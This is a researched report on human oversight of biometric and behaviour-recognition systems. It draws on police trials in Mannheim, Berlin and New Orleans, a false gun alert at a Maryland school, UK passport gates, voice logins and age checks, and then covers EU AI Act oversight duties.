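Mannheim's police have been testing behaviour recognition since 2018. The software, from a research institute in Karlsruhe, draws a stick figure over each person and classifies the way its limbs move. Usable footage of real violence is scarce, so officers act out fights from scripts. They had made about 2,000 such films by August 2026 and planned 10,000, according to *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* (netzpolitik.org, 2026). It is unclear how well these films substitute for footage of real fights, since the officers hold back their blows.

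Eight years of testing have produced few public figures. In an earlier reply, published by the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the interior ministry said that the alarms served only to develop the system. Staff didn't log them in a standard way, so nobody could compare what the software had detected with what had mattered to the police. The same reply called the results very reliable and robust, although nobody had counted the alarms.

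By August 2026 the police had acknowledged daily false alarms and an error rate in the "lower double digits", but would not tell netzpolitik.org how many alarms there had been in 2025. Without that total, the error rate is not enough to estimate the work involved. If 15 per cent of alarms are false, 20 alarms include three false ones and 2,000 include 300. AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance* reports that the system sent the police false alarms about hugs.

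Hamburg reported that the software found eleven incidents that mattered to the police in a three-month test on one square, according to a German Press Agency story in Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg*. That is about one every eight days. The city's interior ministry considered the benefit established on this basis, but the benefit also depends on how many alerts were false and how many of the eleven incidents officers would have spotted anyway.

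Mannheim is well placed to answer the second question because it runs ordinary screens alongside what it calls a black monitor, which stays dark until the software detects suspicious behaviour. Officers who use only the black monitor don't watch people who are doing nothing wrong, which protects privacy, but they also can't notice what the software misses. The police could measure how much it misses only while the ordinary screens are still on, by listing every incident that officers spot on them and checking how many also appeared on the black monitor.

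Berlin's police switched on 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in the Kreuzberg district, on 28 October 2026. *Berlin startet Verhaltensscanner im öffentlichen Raum* (Meier, 2026) reports that the software sends an alarm to the police control room when it calculates a high enough probability of a crime or a person on the ground. Iris Spranger, the city's interior senator, told the press that officers see only stick figures and that a person decides what to do, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Die Berliner Polizei setzt auf KI*. If officers see nothing else before they decide, this privacy measure weakens the human check. A stick figure with its arms round another's neck could be strangling or greeting someone, and officers can't see the faces and clothes that would help them tell which.

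An officer's decision in Berlin also has a longer-lasting effect than in most control rooms. *Verhaltensscanner Berlin* (2026), a trade-press article, reports that the supplier trains the software further on people's movements once an officer has confirmed or rejected an alert. Careful decisions should improve the software. But if tired officers reject alerts about real fights, the software may learn to stop reporting them, and nobody will see the alerts that would have exposed the mistake.

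A reporter for *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* (2026) saw a scuffle over medicines on the square the day after the official opening. A man shoved a woman, she tried to fend off his arm, and no police intervened. The cameras may have missed it, the software may have scored it too low, or an officer may have seen it and reasonably decided not to intervene. Only police records could show which explanation is correct. A provisional coalition agreement provides for the police themselves to carry out an evaluation in 2028, but a paper from the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, schedules a second site for the end of 2026.

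### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. They made him kneel and handcuffed him. He had been holding a crisp packet. The school's cameras feed Omnilert, a program that looks for guns, and Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police, sets out what happened:

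| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | The school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a Maryland Safe Schools facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
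| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Three people reviewed the picture and correctly rejected the alert within about two minutes. Under the district's rules, nothing more should have happened.

Maryland's inspector general for education found that fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The district says that recipients other than the reviewers get these messages only to keep them informed. The principal opened the text message, followed its link to the video and enlarged the picture of Allen's hand. A second text announced the cancellation, but someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook it. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

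As the information was passed on, an unconfirmed alert about an object also became a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which gives officers reason to expect a gun. One of the reviewers worked with the police department, and ten of the department's staff had received the original notification. The published timeline does not indicate that the officers on their way to the school learned of the cancellation.

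Omnilert defended its system in a CNN story carried by ABC17 News, saying that it identifies a possible threat and passes it to people for review. The official procedure does require safety staff to validate an alert before they notify the police, but this alert influenced the principal before anyone had checked it.

The district could send unreviewed alerts to the reviewers alone. In a real shooting, everyone else would then be warned a minute or two later, which is a serious objection. At Kenwood the delay would have done no harm, because the reviewers had finished eleven minutes before the principal contacted the school's officer. If the district wants to keep the early warning, the cancellation should replace the alert on every screen, and anyone about to call the police should have to check the alert's current status. The inspector general's recommendations partly address the problem.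 They are that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police together twice a year. Investigators could not confirm the district's account of its earlier training, because the district had no attendance records. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, they also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

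The cause of the alert is still disputed. A company spokesperson said the lighting and other problems with the image made the packet look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, near his hip, with something protruding slightly beyond the fingers. If the inspector general is right, a reviewer would have to judge how a person is holding something, which is harder to rule out at a glance than a crisp packet.

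Allen is Black, and his family believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, and The Banner explains that the software doesn't consider race and looks only at moving objects. That doesn't rule out bias, because a program that never receives a person's race can still make more errors with dark skin in poor light. Comparing false alerts across groups would show whether this happens. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, a question that testing the software can't settle.

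### When alerts outnumber the people checking them

The Baltimore County system has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. People who repeatedly see alerts come to nothing tend to respond more slowly or look less carefully, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. It has the opposite effect to automation bias, because a fatigued operator dismisses too many alerts.

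The workload is easy to estimate:

operators needed = (alerts per hour × seconds per check) / (3,600 × share of each hour available for checking)

Suppose a control room monitors 72 cameras, as many as Mannheim had in August 2026, and that each camera raises one alert an hour and a proper check takes 45 seconds. (Both rates are invented.) The checks take 72 × 45 = 3,240 seconds, or 90 per cent of one operator's hour. If operators can spend only 60 per cent of their time on checks, because they also have to radio colleagues, write logs and rest, the room needs 3,240 / (3,600 × 0.6) = 1.5 operators, which means two on duty. Staffing two seats day and night takes about ten employees.

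One operator may not be enough, even if checking alerts takes only 90 per cent of their time, because alerts don't arrive evenly. When several arrive together they form a queue, and the queue grows quickly as the operator's spare time shrinks. The table uses a standard queueing model in which alerts arrive at random and some checks take much longer than others.

| Alerts per hour | Share of one operator's time | Average wait with one operator | Average wait with two |
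|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 45 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 60 | 75% | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 72 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 80 | 100% | Grows without limit | 15 seconds |

When alerts rise from 60 to 72 an hour, the wait for a lone operator to check one triples to nearly seven minutes, and most fights are over by then. If every check took exactly 45 seconds, the waits for one operator would be half as long, but that is still too slow for a stabbing.

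A lone operator can also clear the queue by spending less time on each alert. If each check takes 20 seconds, the average wait at 72 alerts an hour falls to about 13 seconds. A supervisor who measures only response times will see a great improvement. Counting correct decisions will not reveal the problem either. At this rate the cameras raise 1,728 alerts a day, and if five concern real incidents, an operator who cancels every alert without looking will be right 99.7 per cent of the time.

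Adding staff is one remedy, but it is expensive and leaves operators with the same tedious false alerts. Reducing the number of false alerts helps with both problems. Berlin's tender set a ceiling of 25 per cent on false alarms. In the netzpolitik.org interview, Davy Wang, a lawyer at the civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, calls this quite a lot, but says that without a fixed ceiling the police could decide for themselves how many false suspicions are acceptable. The limit may be stricter than it sounds. If the cameras at Kottbusser Tor correctly report three incidents a day, it allows one false alarm a day across all 30 cameras. The supplier could meet it by setting a high threshold and missing more fights, so a ceiling on false alarms needs a matching limit on misses.

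The number of alerts a person can handle also depends on what else they have to do. WIRED reported that the Willesden Green software raised more than 44,000 alerts in a year and sent 19,000 of them to staff in real time. The real-time alerts averaged about 52 a day, which would be a light load for someone at a screen, but TfL designed the trial to notify station staff, who also have passengers to help. A later London trial uses software that detects people on the tracks, and its alerts go to a control centre. The French evaluators likewise found that the value of an alert depended on having enough people to process it and act on it, and the software was supposed to relieve a shortage of those people.

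## Systems that act without a person checking first

A passport gate acts on its own results, so there is no queue of alerts for an operator to clear. David Neal, then the independent inspector of UK borders, counted 293 of these gates at 21 British ports in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024). According to his earlier report, *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022), more than 260 million passengers had used them by July 2020.

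### From the passport reader to the barrier

At an automated border gate, the traveller lays the passport's photo page on a reader. Software reads the passport's chip, which holds a copy of the photograph, and checks a digital signature that would expose any change to the data. A camera photographs the traveller's face, and the software scores how similar that picture is to the one on the chip. The system also checks the traveller's details against border and security records. If the similarity score exceeds the threshold and the records show no reason to stop the traveller, the gate opens. Otherwise it stays shut, and an officer at a desk checks the traveller.

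Border Force, which runs the gates, says little about how they are set. In *Border Force letter about eGates*, addressed to passengers who had written in, the agency's chief operating officer, Dann, confirms that the gates compare faces and check records but declines to disclose the security arrangements.

When an ePassport gate stays shut, the reason often has nothing to do with face recognition. *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, government guidance updated in November 2026, lists worn chips, missing digital travel permission and faults in the gate itself. Officers may also need to establish how a child is related to the adult they are travelling with. According to the guidance, Border Force can't always explain a refusal, so some travellers never learn whether the software failed to recognise them.

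Three kinds of officer work around the gates. Roving officers watch the queue for children at risk and anyone else who needs a closer look, monitoring officers supervise the gates on screens and can intervene, and referrals officers deal with people the gates reject. Under Border Force's procedures, the gates must not be opened unless a monitoring officer and a referrals officer are present. Officers are therefore on the loop for every traveller, but the gates can let someone through without an officer approving it first.

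### The errors that nobody sees

The Home Office records a "control breach" when a gate lets someone through in error. Neal found that recorded breaches were rare, and that most came from gate failures and some from mistakes by passengers or staff. But the record can include only breaches that somebody noticed, and an impostor whom the gate wrongly accepts has good reason to keep quiet. Wrongful refusals are easier to detect because the traveller is sent to an officer and can complain.

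Britain does not appear to publish error rates for the face comparison at its automated border gates. Technical guidelines from Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommend a false match rate of 0.1 per cent or lower, with no more than 5 per cent of genuine travellers wrongly refused. If 100,000 people use gates that only just meet those limits, and ten of them carry somebody else's passport, the gates will refuse about 5,000 genuine travellers and almost certainly all ten impostors. Officers at the desk then have to identify the impostors, who make up about one in 500 of the people refused.

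Current software can do better, as the tests by Edakoth and colleagues showed. But those tests used good photographs, while a gate has to compare a tired passenger with a picture that may be nearly ten years old.

The 0.1 per cent figure also understates the risk, because it describes pairs of strangers. Someone who borrows or buys a passport will look for one whose owner resembles them. If gates accepted one in five such lookalikes (an invented rate), two of the ten impostors would get in. The other eight would go to the desk among its 5,000 genuine travellers, and nobody would notice that two were missing.

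Random checks beyond the gates would also reveal little about how often the gates are wrong. If two in every 100,000 accepted travellers are impostors and staff re-examine 10,000 of them, there is an 82 per cent chance that the sample contains no impostor. The checks are still worth making because they may deter people and they catch problems the gates do not check for. In 2023 Neal's inspectors saw a roving officer examine the passport of someone entitled to use the gates and find that pages were missing.

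Attack tests can partly measure how often a system accepts impostors, because the testers know who the impostors are. They present printed photographs, masks, videos and other people's passports, and count how many attacks of each type succeed. If none of 300 attempts with masks succeeds, the true success rate for those masks is probably below 1 per cent. The result doesn't apply to kinds of attack that the testers didn't try.

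One attack succeeds even when the gate works correctly. In *The Magic Passport* (2014), Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni blended two people's faces into one picture and found that commercial software matched it to both. If a passport office accepts such a picture, two people can share a genuine passport, because both resemble the photograph on its chip. Preventing this is up to the passport office. Since May 2025, Germany has required digital photographs that are either taken at the office or sent by an approved photographer over a secure connection.

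### The desk behind the gates

Neal's inspectors visited Heathrow, Luton and Stansted in May 2023 to watch the staff who are supposed to compensate for the automation. Most referrals officers were alert and understood their job, but they spent much of their time on people the gates should not have sent them.

Many of the travellers the gates refused were EU citizens living in Britain. This happened because Home Office systems still held records of their old, unsuccessful applications to stay, although the department had since granted them permission. Stansted needed six officers at the desks during the inspectors' visit, and Luton often used four. The desks have equipment that compares a traveller's face with the passport again, and officers are supposed to consider using it. The inspectors never saw anyone do so, perhaps because so few refusals involved face matching.

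Supervision was weaker than the written rules called for. Border Force guidance limits a shift at the monitoring screens to an hour, but inspectors saw people there for three times as long. The guidance also recommends at least two roving officers when ten or more gates are open. At Stansted, 30 gates were open with one roving officer, and staff said there was sometimes none. Officers lacked radios, so they shouted or waved to each other across the hall. At Heathrow, a referrals officer left the desk to deal with a passenger who was the subject of an alert. A colleague used his own mobile phone to call for a manager, who took eight minutes to arrive.

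Neal concluded that border protection was "neither effective nor efficient". That is a harsh verdict to base on short visits to three airports, and it concerns staffing more than the gates' accuracy. The Home Office has a fair argument that gates free trained officers for work that needs them. In its *Response to the re-inspection of ePassport gates*, the Home Office fully accepted five of the six recommendations and partly accepted the other. But it had also accepted the one-hour limit after the first inspection, then closed the matter after reissuing the instructions.

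Officers at the desk also have to handle every traveller when all the gates fail. On the evening of 7 May 2024, a network fault shut down gates at airports across the country for several hours. If one traveller in 20 normally needs an officer, an outage multiplies the demand for officers by 20, and no airport keeps that many on standby. Still, a traveller refused at the border is better off than most people refused by an automatic system, because an officer is nearby, the delay usually lasts minutes, and the passport that the machine rejected can still prove their identity.

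### Logging in by voice

Some banks let customers log in to telephone banking by voice. The customer first records a phrase, often "my voice is my password". On later calls, the software compares the caller's voice with the recording and opens the account if the match scores above a threshold. HSBC introduced this in Britain in 2016, and said in 2021 that it had stopped £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. That figure covers only the fraud the bank noticed, so it leaves out any fraudster whose voice the software accepted.

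In 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons asked his non-identical twin to imitate him on the phone to HSBC. The software rejected the brother seven times and accepted him on the eighth. He could see balances and recent transactions, though he could not withdraw money. Allowing so many attempts was a human decision, and an expensive one. If an attacker succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of getting in within *k* attempts is

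1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An imitation that works one time in ten succeeds 57 per cent of the time over eight attempts, and 27 per cent over three.

An impostor no longer needs to sound like the account holder to get past a voice login, because software can clone the voice. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox reported for Vice that he had got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a synthetic copy of his voice, which he made with a free online service. He also needed his date of birth, which is seldom hard to find. Lloyds replied that voice login was optional and safer than traditional security questions. The safety claim has some merit, since criminals buy stolen answers in bulk. But a customer whose voice has been copied can't change it as they would a stolen password.

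Banks and their suppliers have added software that looks for traces of synthetic speech. *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) showed how to remove many of those traces. The attack beat Amazon's voice login for call centres 10 per cent of the time with one four-second recording and more than 40 per cent of the time within 30 seconds. Its success rate reached 99 per cent against some weaker systems after six attempts. Amazon later announced that it would end support for its voice login in May 2026.

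Asking a clerk to listen would not help much, because people accept cloned voices almost as readily as genuine ones. A bank can control a voice login better by capping the number of attempts, requiring a second proof of identity before any payment leaves the account, and testing the login with clones of its staff's voices. It will also learn of some wrongful acceptances when customers report missing money. But customers may not notice a fraudster who only reads the balance, perhaps to make a later phone call to them more convincing.

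A genuine customer who fails a voice check because of a cold needs another way to access the account, usually through a clerk who asks security questions. A fraudster can use the same route by failing the voice check on purpose and then giving a stolen date of birth. The account is only as safe as the weaker of the two routes, so testing the voice software alone doesn't show how secure the account is.

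### When a refusal costs work or a service

Pa Edrissa Manjang delivered food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire. He regularly had to take a selfie in the app, and software compared it with his stored photograph to check that nobody else was using his account. In 2021 Uber removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches". Manjang, who is Black, brought a discrimination claim with the support of Britain's equality regulator and his union.

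The regulator said Manjang had no clear and effective way to challenge the technology. Uber said that its checks include robust human review, and that automated face verification was not the reason he lost access. The two sides settled in March 2024, so no tribunal decided which account was right. Even on Uber's account, the arrangement served Manjang badly. He could have shown any official his face and documents within a minute, but restoring his access took far longer, and he could not earn money through the app in the meantime.

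Age checks refuse people on a much larger scale. Since July 2025, pornography sites in Britain have had to use highly effective ones, and one permitted method estimates a person's age from a selfie. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in 2024 that the best software it tested on visa photographs was wrong by 3.1 years on average. If those errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, they have a standard deviation of about 3.9 years, and the choice of threshold has these effects:

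| True age | Let in if the estimate must be at least 18 | Let in if the estimate must be at least 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 1% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

The stricter setting, a threshold of 25, keeps out nearly all 16-year-olds but also nine in ten 20-year-olds. Whoever chooses it has in effect decided that most young adults must show a document to get in. Newer software will make smaller errors, which would reduce the number of people affected, but whoever sets the threshold would still be making this choice.

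When a system gets a person's age wrong, the fallback is for them to send an identity document. Some adults have no passport or driving licence, and others reasonably don't want to send one to a website. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained pictures of identity documents from about 70,000 users, which a contractor had been using to review appeals about age.

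A second form of proof is also useless if nobody will accept it. In September 2023 the face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged a visitor, Jason Killinger, as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a photo driving licence, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The police officer who came suspected that someone at the licensing department had helped Killinger get the licence. A sergeant told the officer to arrest him so that fingerprints could establish who he was.

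The officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that a former guard swore that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were false, some with similarity scores of 100 per cent. The casino's security director put the rate at around 10 per cent. At either rate, a valid licence was stronger evidence than the alert. Staff and police had every chance to step in, so the alert did not take effect by itself, but they treated it as settled and the man's documents as what needed explaining.

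### New Orleans

In July 2022 the New Orleans city council voted four to two to let police use face recognition for 39 listed crimes, partly reversing a 2020 ban, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. In August the council added safeguards by six votes to none. It had planned to require a judge to approve each request, but dropped the idea after judges objected that they first needed to understand the technology better, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

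The rules required human review before any result reached an investigator. A detective had to send a still image to a state-run centre in Baton Rouge, where trained examiners searched a database and returned a match only if at least two of them agreed. Police had to report their searches to the council and could not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool".

From early 2023, officers also received matches without any examiner being involved. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that a private non-profit organisation, Project NOLA, was sending automatic alerts to an app on officers' phones. Its founder, former police officer Bryan Lagarde, had built a network of about 5,000 cameras on private buildings, about 200 of which could recognise faces. When the software matched a face to the network's watchlist, officers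 received a name and a location. They would quickly research the person, go there and try to make an arrest.

By the network's own count, its face recognition cameras played a part in at least 34 arrests. The official route, through examiners at a state centre, had led to one since October 2022. Investigators complained that the centre took too long and often found nothing, and people are more likely to bypass a safeguard that slow. But the two systems did different jobs, since the examiners tried to identify unknown faces while the cameras looked for people whose names were already on a list. Nobody outside the network can say how many of its alerts were wrong, because it publishes no full record of them and the police left all these cases out of their reports to the council.

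Not all the arrests rested on an alert alone. In 2024, a detective looking for a phone thief got a possible name from Project NOLA. The detective did the checking that investigators in other cases skipped, comparing the man's appearance and tattoos with photographs on social media, and then obtained a warrant. The network added the man to its watchlist, and its cameras found him a few days later. The police report said that Lagarde had helped identify the man but did not mention face recognition, so the man's lawyer could not have learned from it that there was a match to question.

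On 8 April 2025 the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Lagarde by email to turn off the automatic alerts until she was sure they complied with the law. A captain had raised the problem during a review. The Post had been requesting records since February and published its investigation in May.

Supporters' best example came the same month. After ten men escaped from the city's jail, state police sent the men's details to the network at 10.35 one morning. The cameras found two of them in the French Quarter less than ten minutes later, and officers arrested one, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial*. Few people would want police to wait for the examiners in Baton Rouge in such a case, but a trained operator could have compared the faces in well under a minute, as operators in London do.

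Since the pause, the alerts have gone to Project NOLA's staff, who pass wanted people's locations to city police by phone, text and email. Lagarde calls these messages "unsolicited" tips. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), an NPR report, describes a computer voice announcing matches with a list of about 250 people. State and federal agencies still receive matches.

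This puts a person between the software and the city's police, which is an improvement on an automatic message but much less than the council's rule required. Lagarde said that the system produces hundreds of hits on busy days. At 300 a day, his staff would receive as many alerts in a week as London's police handled in a year, and no published figures show how many they reject. The people who check the matches work for the organisation that chooses the names. Lagarde told the local television station WDSU, in *Face Value*, that the network scans only for people with felony warrants, but he told NPR that it also scans for some people he tracks on his own initiative because they appear to be involved in serious crime.

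City police may not have kept to the pause either. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), written for the ACLU, cites emails from November 2025 in which officers sent Lagarde photographs so that he could find suspects. In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account. When the researcher who obtained the emails complained, the department replied that such requests were not a "use" of face recognition. Under that interpretation, the rule on examiners would not apply to these requests.

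Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government system would be. Police can't search it or change the watchlist. He asks for a case number with each request from law enforcement and says the network deletes video after 30 days. The people who host the cameras can unplug them if they lose trust in him. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared a tip from Lagarde to one from a neighbour who sees a crime from her window.

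Keeping police out of the controls prevents some abuses, such as an officer looking up a former partner. The comparison with a neighbour is weaker, because a neighbour doesn't check every passer-by on 200 cameras against a watchlist that includes photographs from detectives of people they want found. Hosts can unplug the cameras, but this is a poor check on mistakes. A bar owner sees neither the watchlist nor the false matches, and a person wrongly flagged outside the bar can't unplug the camera.

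Kirkpatrick asked the council in the summer of 2025 to permit live alerts, though she would prefer the city to run its own system. Two council members, Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green, had drafted an ordinance to widen police use. Agaro (2025) objected in *Project Dystopia* that the council would be rewarding with more power a department that had broken modest limits. Thomas withdrew the ordinance in August 2025 after several postponements, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). His campaign said the ordinance needed further study, partly because of a new state law on immigration enforcement. The ACLU of Louisiana raises a related worry that state or federal agencies could take over a city-run system.

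The New Orleans Police Department has also drafted a new policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*. It would let officers use face recognition to locate people in some circumstances, such as when there is a valid arrest warrant, generally with a lieutenant's written approval. Officers could not stop someone based only on a match, or arrest someone based only on a match and a line-up. They would have to log every request and use, including those made through an outside organisation. That could close the gap if the department stops defining "use" so narrowly.

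The argument was still going on in September 2026. In The Lens' *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026), Bruce Reilly of the campaign group Voice of the Experienced called for a halt to the expansion of surveillance and complained that nobody had been held accountable for the breach of the city's rules. Days later, in The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026), a man who has worked with a local youth charity for 16 years described how a different private system, at a casino, had led police to link him publicly to a crime he did not commit. He wrote that he hired a lawyer and sent letters to the city, and that the mayor's office never replied. He got a hearing only because someone at his church knew a council member, Eugene Green.

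### Checked and autonomous deployments compared

The table lists deployments in which a person checks first, such as London's street cameras, alongside autonomous ones, such as passport gates, voice logins and the New Orleans alerts before the pause.

| | A person checks first | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds in a control room, days at an examiners' office | Seconds |
| Volume | Limited by the number of trained staff | Limited mainly by equipment, until people need the fallback |
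| Errors that people see | False matches that a reviewer or officer catches; missed matches stay hidden | At gates and logins, wrongful refusals; with alerts, false matches that officers follow up |
| Who answers for them | The reviewer and the deployer, if records show who decided | The deployer, which may blame the supplier; in New Orleans, police and network could each point to the other |
| How a person contests the result | By showing identification to the officer, then by complaint | Through a desk, another proof of identity or an appeal, where the deployer provides one |

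## What the law requires of human control

Two laws set most of the European Union's rules on who must check a recognition system's results. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on deployers and on providers, the companies that make AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from important decisions that a machine makes alone. Britain has its own version of the GDPR and plans a separate law on face recognition.

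### Duties on providers and deployers

The AI Act's duties on human oversight cover systems that it classes as high-risk. In biometrics, these are systems for remote biometric identification, for recognising emotions, and for sorting people by sensitive traits such as ethnic origin. *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires providers to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can, as appropriate and proportionate:

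- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse a result
- stop it with a "stop" button or something similar.

*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article mentions time. A regulator could treat time as part of "necessary support", but a deployer who leaves one operator with a seven-minute queue of alerts could argue that it has complied.

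Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in these duties, because providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but psychologists trace the bias partly to staff motivation and how work is organised, which the deployer controls. Awareness may also achieve little, since people in the face-matching experiments followed unreliable labels even after being told to ignore them. A breach would also be hard to prove, because showing that a reviewer relied too heavily on the machine usually requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would at least give regulators something more definite to enforce than awareness.

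### The two-person rule and the meaning of "remote"

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification is important because a second reviewer who knows the first one's answer tends to follow it. The practice in British police forces, where an operator and a street officer discuss an alert and reach a joint view, would probably not meet the requirement.

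The EU AI Act's requirement that two people verify each identification does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. There is a case for this exception when police use live recognition in the street, where a second reviewer may mean losing many correct alerts for each error prevented. The case is much weaker for database searches, where police have time and most candidates are wrong. But the Act leaves legislators free to apply the exception to both. The Commission also counts software that recognises public figures in media archives as remote identification, so the rule could be stricter for a broadcaster than for a police force.

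Many systems fall outside the rule because they are not "remote". *Recital 17*, an explanatory passage that the European Commission publishes with the Act, defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. It excludes verification, on the ground that confirming one person's identity is likely to affect rights less than scanning large numbers of people who are not actively involved.

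*Biometrics*, a page of the European Commission's guidance, gives examples of what counts as remote identification. If cameras in a stadium's walls film an incident and the operator later searches a database for the offenders, that is remote identification. A camera at the entrance that checks arriving fans against a list of banned people is not, because fans actively step in front of it to get in. Logging in to a bank by voice, face recognition at the door of a secure building, and age estimation are also outside the category.

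The stadium example is hard to reconcile with the reason for excluding verification. The system compares each fan at the entrance with everyone on the banned list, just as a police camera system compares passers-by with everyone on a watchlist. If it wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000, it will flag about four innocent ticket-holders in a crowd of 40,000. They took part in the check only because they wanted to watch the match and there was no other way in. Under the Commission's reading, a single steward or an automatic barrier could turn them away without breaching the two-person rule.

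Most autonomous deployments, such as passport gates and voice logins, therefore fall outside the Act's strictest rule on human checking. This is reasonable for gates, because a second form of proof and an officer are readily available. People refused by a login or an age check depend more on data protection law.

### Police searches and emotion recognition

Article 5 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, bans police from using live remote identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law that allows the use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each deployment beforehand. In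 an emergency, police may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours.

London's deployments would fail these tests. The Met's own officers approve them, and its watchlists can include people under court orders and people suspected of theft, which is not a listed offence. The Act also allows police to use a live system only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted people, which is hard to reconcile with a list of about 15,500 names.

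The Act is less strict about searches of recorded images. For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, Article 26 requires police to request authorisation from a judge, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review, no later than 48 hours after the search. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. This exemption would cover the ordinary case of a detective searching with a CCTV still, as in the search that led to Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida.

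Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely" on the output of such a search. This rule might not have helped Dillon either, because a witness had also picked him from a line-up, and the police could have said they relied on both. Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on the search, police can avoid it by relying on any second piece of evidence, even one that repeats the software's mistake.

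Article 5 also bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Whether the ban applies depends more on where the software is used and whom it observes than on the technology. The Commission treats software that detects anger in a call-centre customer's voice as high-risk but permissible, whereas an employer who used it on staff would ordinarily break the ban. The ban does not cover a system that detects a driver falling asleep, because tiredness is a physical state, not an emotion.

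The Commission considers body-camera software that flags an "aggressive posture" to be emotion recognition, because it infers anger from the way someone stands. The software is therefore high-risk, but the two-person rule covers only remote identification, so one officer could act alone on an alert that is much harder to check than a face match.

### When the duties apply

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applied as of early December 2026. They were due to start that August, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed the duties. The dates below come from that law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the last, which comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act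 Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Limits on live police identification, and the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | In force since 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for biometric systems new to the market | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
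| The same duties, for other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |
| AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as those for borders and visas | 31 December 2030 |

The law treats older systems generously. Every unit of a model counts as old if a provider lawfully sold one unit before the deadline. A supermarket could therefore install face recognition in 2029 with no duties under Article 14 or 26 if the model dates from 2027 and its design has not changed significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, which is unfortunate because newer face recognition software tends to be more accurate.

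### Decisions that only look human

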